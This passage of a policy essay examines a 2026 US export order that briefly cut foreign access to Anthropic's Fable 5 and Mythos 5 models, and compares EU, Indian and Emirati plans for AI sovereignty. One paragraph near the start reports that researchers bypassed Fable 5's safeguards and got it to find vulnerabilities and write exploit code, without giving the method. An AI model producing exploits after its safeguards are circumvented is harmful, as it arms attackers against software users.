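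Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had to go back to a weaker model but did not lose AI altogether. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on it. Losing a model they had used for a year would have been much more disruptive.

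The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep these capabilities from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so the company's account cannot be compared with an official one.

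The legal basis was probably the same 2018 law that underlies the chip controls on China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to every non-American. The models were gone the same evening because the department did not have to publish a rule or warn anyone abroad.

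On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required".

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the letter came with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Governments can also limit access without an export order. That same month, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the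 government's request.

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others said Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

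*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that Europeans overreacted to the order. It describes the order as a hasty response to a security report, made with the only legal tool the administration had, and points out that Washington has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on its allies. This is probably right about the motive, since the order also affected American customers. But it is less reassuring about reliability, because a hospital that loses a service needs the same backup whether the cut-off was a threat or a mistake.

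### Asking for access while planning to need it less

Other governments wanted the models back but also wanted to depend on them less. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and that the episode showed why it needed technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

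The cut-off happened days before a summit of the G7, the group of seven large democracies. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that delegates discussed exempting a limited number of countries or companies from the ban. The leaders asked officials to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The exemptions were still under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

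The EU had more to bargain with later that month, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. France had held out until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American controls on chip technology, which could have restricted sales by the Dutch company ASML. But Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and asked mainly for guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners says he obtained nothing, and that the US had further tightened controls on the most advanced models by October.

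### What the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates are buying

The Commission had published its main plan on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. According to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), it includes a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector. Nolan puts the investment target at €422 billion ($490 billion) over ten years, though the Commission has not settled who will pay. The plan would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or by 17 to 25 per cent a year. Europe's share of world capacity would rise only if other regions grew more slowly.

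The EU also plans to build seven AI gigafactories, or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave these figures at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

Much of the equipment will still be American. The EU is due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under a trade agreement with the United States, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would be open to any supplier. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure. Europe's best-known AI developer, the French company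 Mistral, trails its American rivals.

India started with less money. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about ₹104 billion. The government has used it to give Indian researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips, mostly Nvidia's, and to support companies that train models for Indian languages. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica.

The June directive made that approach look inadequate to many Indians. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion ($5 billion) a year, about 24 times the mission's average annual budget. Others called for using more open-source and Chinese models. A free Chinese model would protect Indian users from an American cut-off, but they would have to wait for Chinese releases, as T-Bank does.

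The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in accepting American conditions. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that American companies would operate the data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

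The United Arab Emirates also has its own model developers. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published the weights of its Falcon-40B model in 2023, but it had relied on American companies to train it, using Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud.

These conditions can change after a data centre is built. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that contains the UAE, according to Morrison Foerster. The UAE had joined Pax Silica by early 2026, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, but membership did not remove the need for licences. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

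| | Buying or building | Main conditions | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Seven gigafactories, more data centres and chip plants | EU rules for some cloud contracts; US export law for chips and models | Most AI chips, most cloud services and the strongest models |
| India | Subsidised compute and models for Indian languages | Indian rules for its funds; US export law for chips | AI chips and the strongest models |
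| UAE | A five-gigawatt campus, its own models and a supply of Nvidia chips | US licences, security checks and reporting | Chips and much of the operation of the data centres |

India and the UAE both train their own models on American chips, although they are sometimes presented as opposites, with India pursuing self-reliance and the UAE buying from America. The UAE can get far more computing capacity by buying from America, but American officials and companies also have more say in how it uses that capacity.

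### Seven gigafactories and three weeks of American spending

The three largest American cloud companies plan up to about $595 billion in capital spending for 2026, or $1.6 billion a day. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

At the exchange rate Nolan uses, the gigafactories' €30 billion is about $35 billion. The three companies will spend 17 times that amount over the year.

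But the companies' figure covers one year, and Europe will need several years to build seven computing centres. Von der Leyen gave no firm timetable with her figure, so the table is based on an assumed period of five years.

| Programme | Total | Period | Average per year | Cloud companies' 2026 spending compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories | $35 billion | 5 years (assumed) | $7 billion | 85 times as much |
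| Whole EU sovereignty package | $490 billion | 10 years | $49 billion | 12 times as much |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft | $595 billion | 2026 | $595 billion | – |

The 85-to-one ratio exaggerates the gap in AI because some of the companies' spending is not on AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all three companies build data centres for ordinary computing as well as AI. Some of those data centres are in Europe and serve European customers. If half of the companies' spending went on AI, the ratio would be about 43 to one. It would also fall if Europe built the gigafactories in less than five years.

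The second row is more useful for judging whether Europe could own every layer, because the sovereignty package also covers chips, cloud services and software. Even if governments and investors provide all the money, average yearly spending under the package would be a twelfth of what three companies plan to spend in 2026. Those companies do not own every layer either, since they depend on TSMC and ASML. To own the whole chain, Europe would have to match American data centres and also build its own equivalent of TSMC.

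Europe could afford the smaller aim of keeping hospitals and tax offices working during a cut-off, even though it could not keep up with the American frontier. Each gigafactory costs about $5 billion, while the computing time for Upstage's Solar Open 2 cost roughly $14 million at South Korean prices. Seven gigafactories could therefore train many models of that size and run them for public services.

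Whether that is enough depends on the task. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that if Europe's models are only a few percentage points behind, an all-out race may not be worth it. She would prefer smaller models that need less electricity. Her argument is persuasive for summarising medical letters, but less so for cybersecurity, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find flaws that the defenders' model misses. European banks had no access to Mythos even before the June order.

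### Building everything at home

Supporters of full national capability want what von der Leyen called a Europe where "nobody has a kill switch". Only a state that makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models is safe from every kind of cut-off listed in the first table. Such a state would also have engineers who could repair and improve the whole system, which the Soviet bloc lacked when it adapted IBM's software.

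Cost is the main obstacle, but Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies digital trade at George Washington University, also objects to policies that hold back foreign AI. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), she distinguishes these policies, which she calls "AI nationalism", from policies that build up a country's own AI. She warns that AI nationalism can backfire and divide the world into countries with AI and countries without it. If every government reserves its market for local suppliers, each supplier has fewer customers to pay for its next model.

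By Aaronson's definition, the gigafactories are not AI nationalism, because building data centres in Europe doesn't cut off anyone's access to anything. The EU's sovereignty levels for cloud services come closer. Heiber (2026), a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that they would make it hard for American companies to handle the EU's more sensitive work. He represents the companies that would lose the contracts. Excluding them from a few critical services seems justified on security grounds, but the case would be much weaker if the rules extended to ordinary office software. The June directive fits Aaronson's definition better than anything in the European package, and it has already had one of the effects she predicted, giving other countries a reason to put up their own barriers.

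### Sharing the cost with allies

Several countries could pay for parts of a system that none can afford alone. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A shared centre could serve whichever partner needed it most, and a supplier would find it harder to ignore a large group of buyers than a single country. The EU and Canada have been looking at closer cooperation, partly for this reason.

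However, the partners would mostly be pooling Nvidia chips. The November rule requires American licences for chips going to Singapore, so a consortium trying to depend less on the US government would need that government's approval to equip a data centre there.

Allies also want different things, as the Unified System's partners did. Within the EU, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly favoured joining Pax Silica, while France and others had doubts. A consortium would need to decide beforehand who gets the computers in an emergency, when every member will want them.

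### Owning something others need

A country could instead specialise in one layer and rely on mutual dependence to protect its access to the rest. The best example is Europe's ASML, which has a monopoly on EUV machines. Joris Teer, an economic security analyst, told Reuters that building on such strengths was Europe's "only viable path" (The Next Web, 2026). EU policy has moved in this direction. The new Chips Act proposal drops the goal of making 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030.

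Pax Silica tested this bargaining power. The EU got an informal promise that it could set its own export rules for ASML's machines, so the Americans evidently valued its membership. But they did not promise it access to chips or models.

One reason may be timing. If Europe stopped ASML's exports, American and Taiwanese chip factories would go on using the machines they have, and the damage would build up over months or years, whereas an American order can shut off a model in an evening. Europe would also hurt its most valuable company and, eventually, its own supply of chips. And ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, which gives Washington some control over the product that is supposed to give Europe leverage. Specialising probably makes a long embargo less likely, but it does little to protect against a sudden one.

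### Buying with safeguards

Most states will keep buying foreign chips and AI services because this gives them the best models at the lowest price. The American government is trying to make this easier. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a programme in which groups of companies that sell American AI abroad can get financing, preferential export licences and diplomatic help. Buyers could ask for commitments in return, such as notice before a service ends, a right to retrieve their data, and spare parts kept on site.

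A company can promise these things, but its government may not let it keep those promises. In June, Anthropic cut off its foreign customers within hours, although it wanted to keep serving them. Poland had a milder form of this problem because, under its licence, it had no say when ICL changed its designs.

The best safeguards therefore work without the supplier's cooperation. A hospital can use Fable 5 for everyday work and keep an open-weight model and a copy of patients' records on its own computers. The backup may be less capable, but neither an American nor a Chinese order can remove it. It needs to be ready beforehand, since staff cannot download, test and connect a model during an emergency.

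This protects existing services better than future ones, because the backup becomes outdated, the chips wear out, and a government that only buys its technology may have nobody who can replace either. Its officials could at least find out how exposed they are by disconnecting a foreign model for a day, without warning the departments that use it, and seeing which offices can still work.
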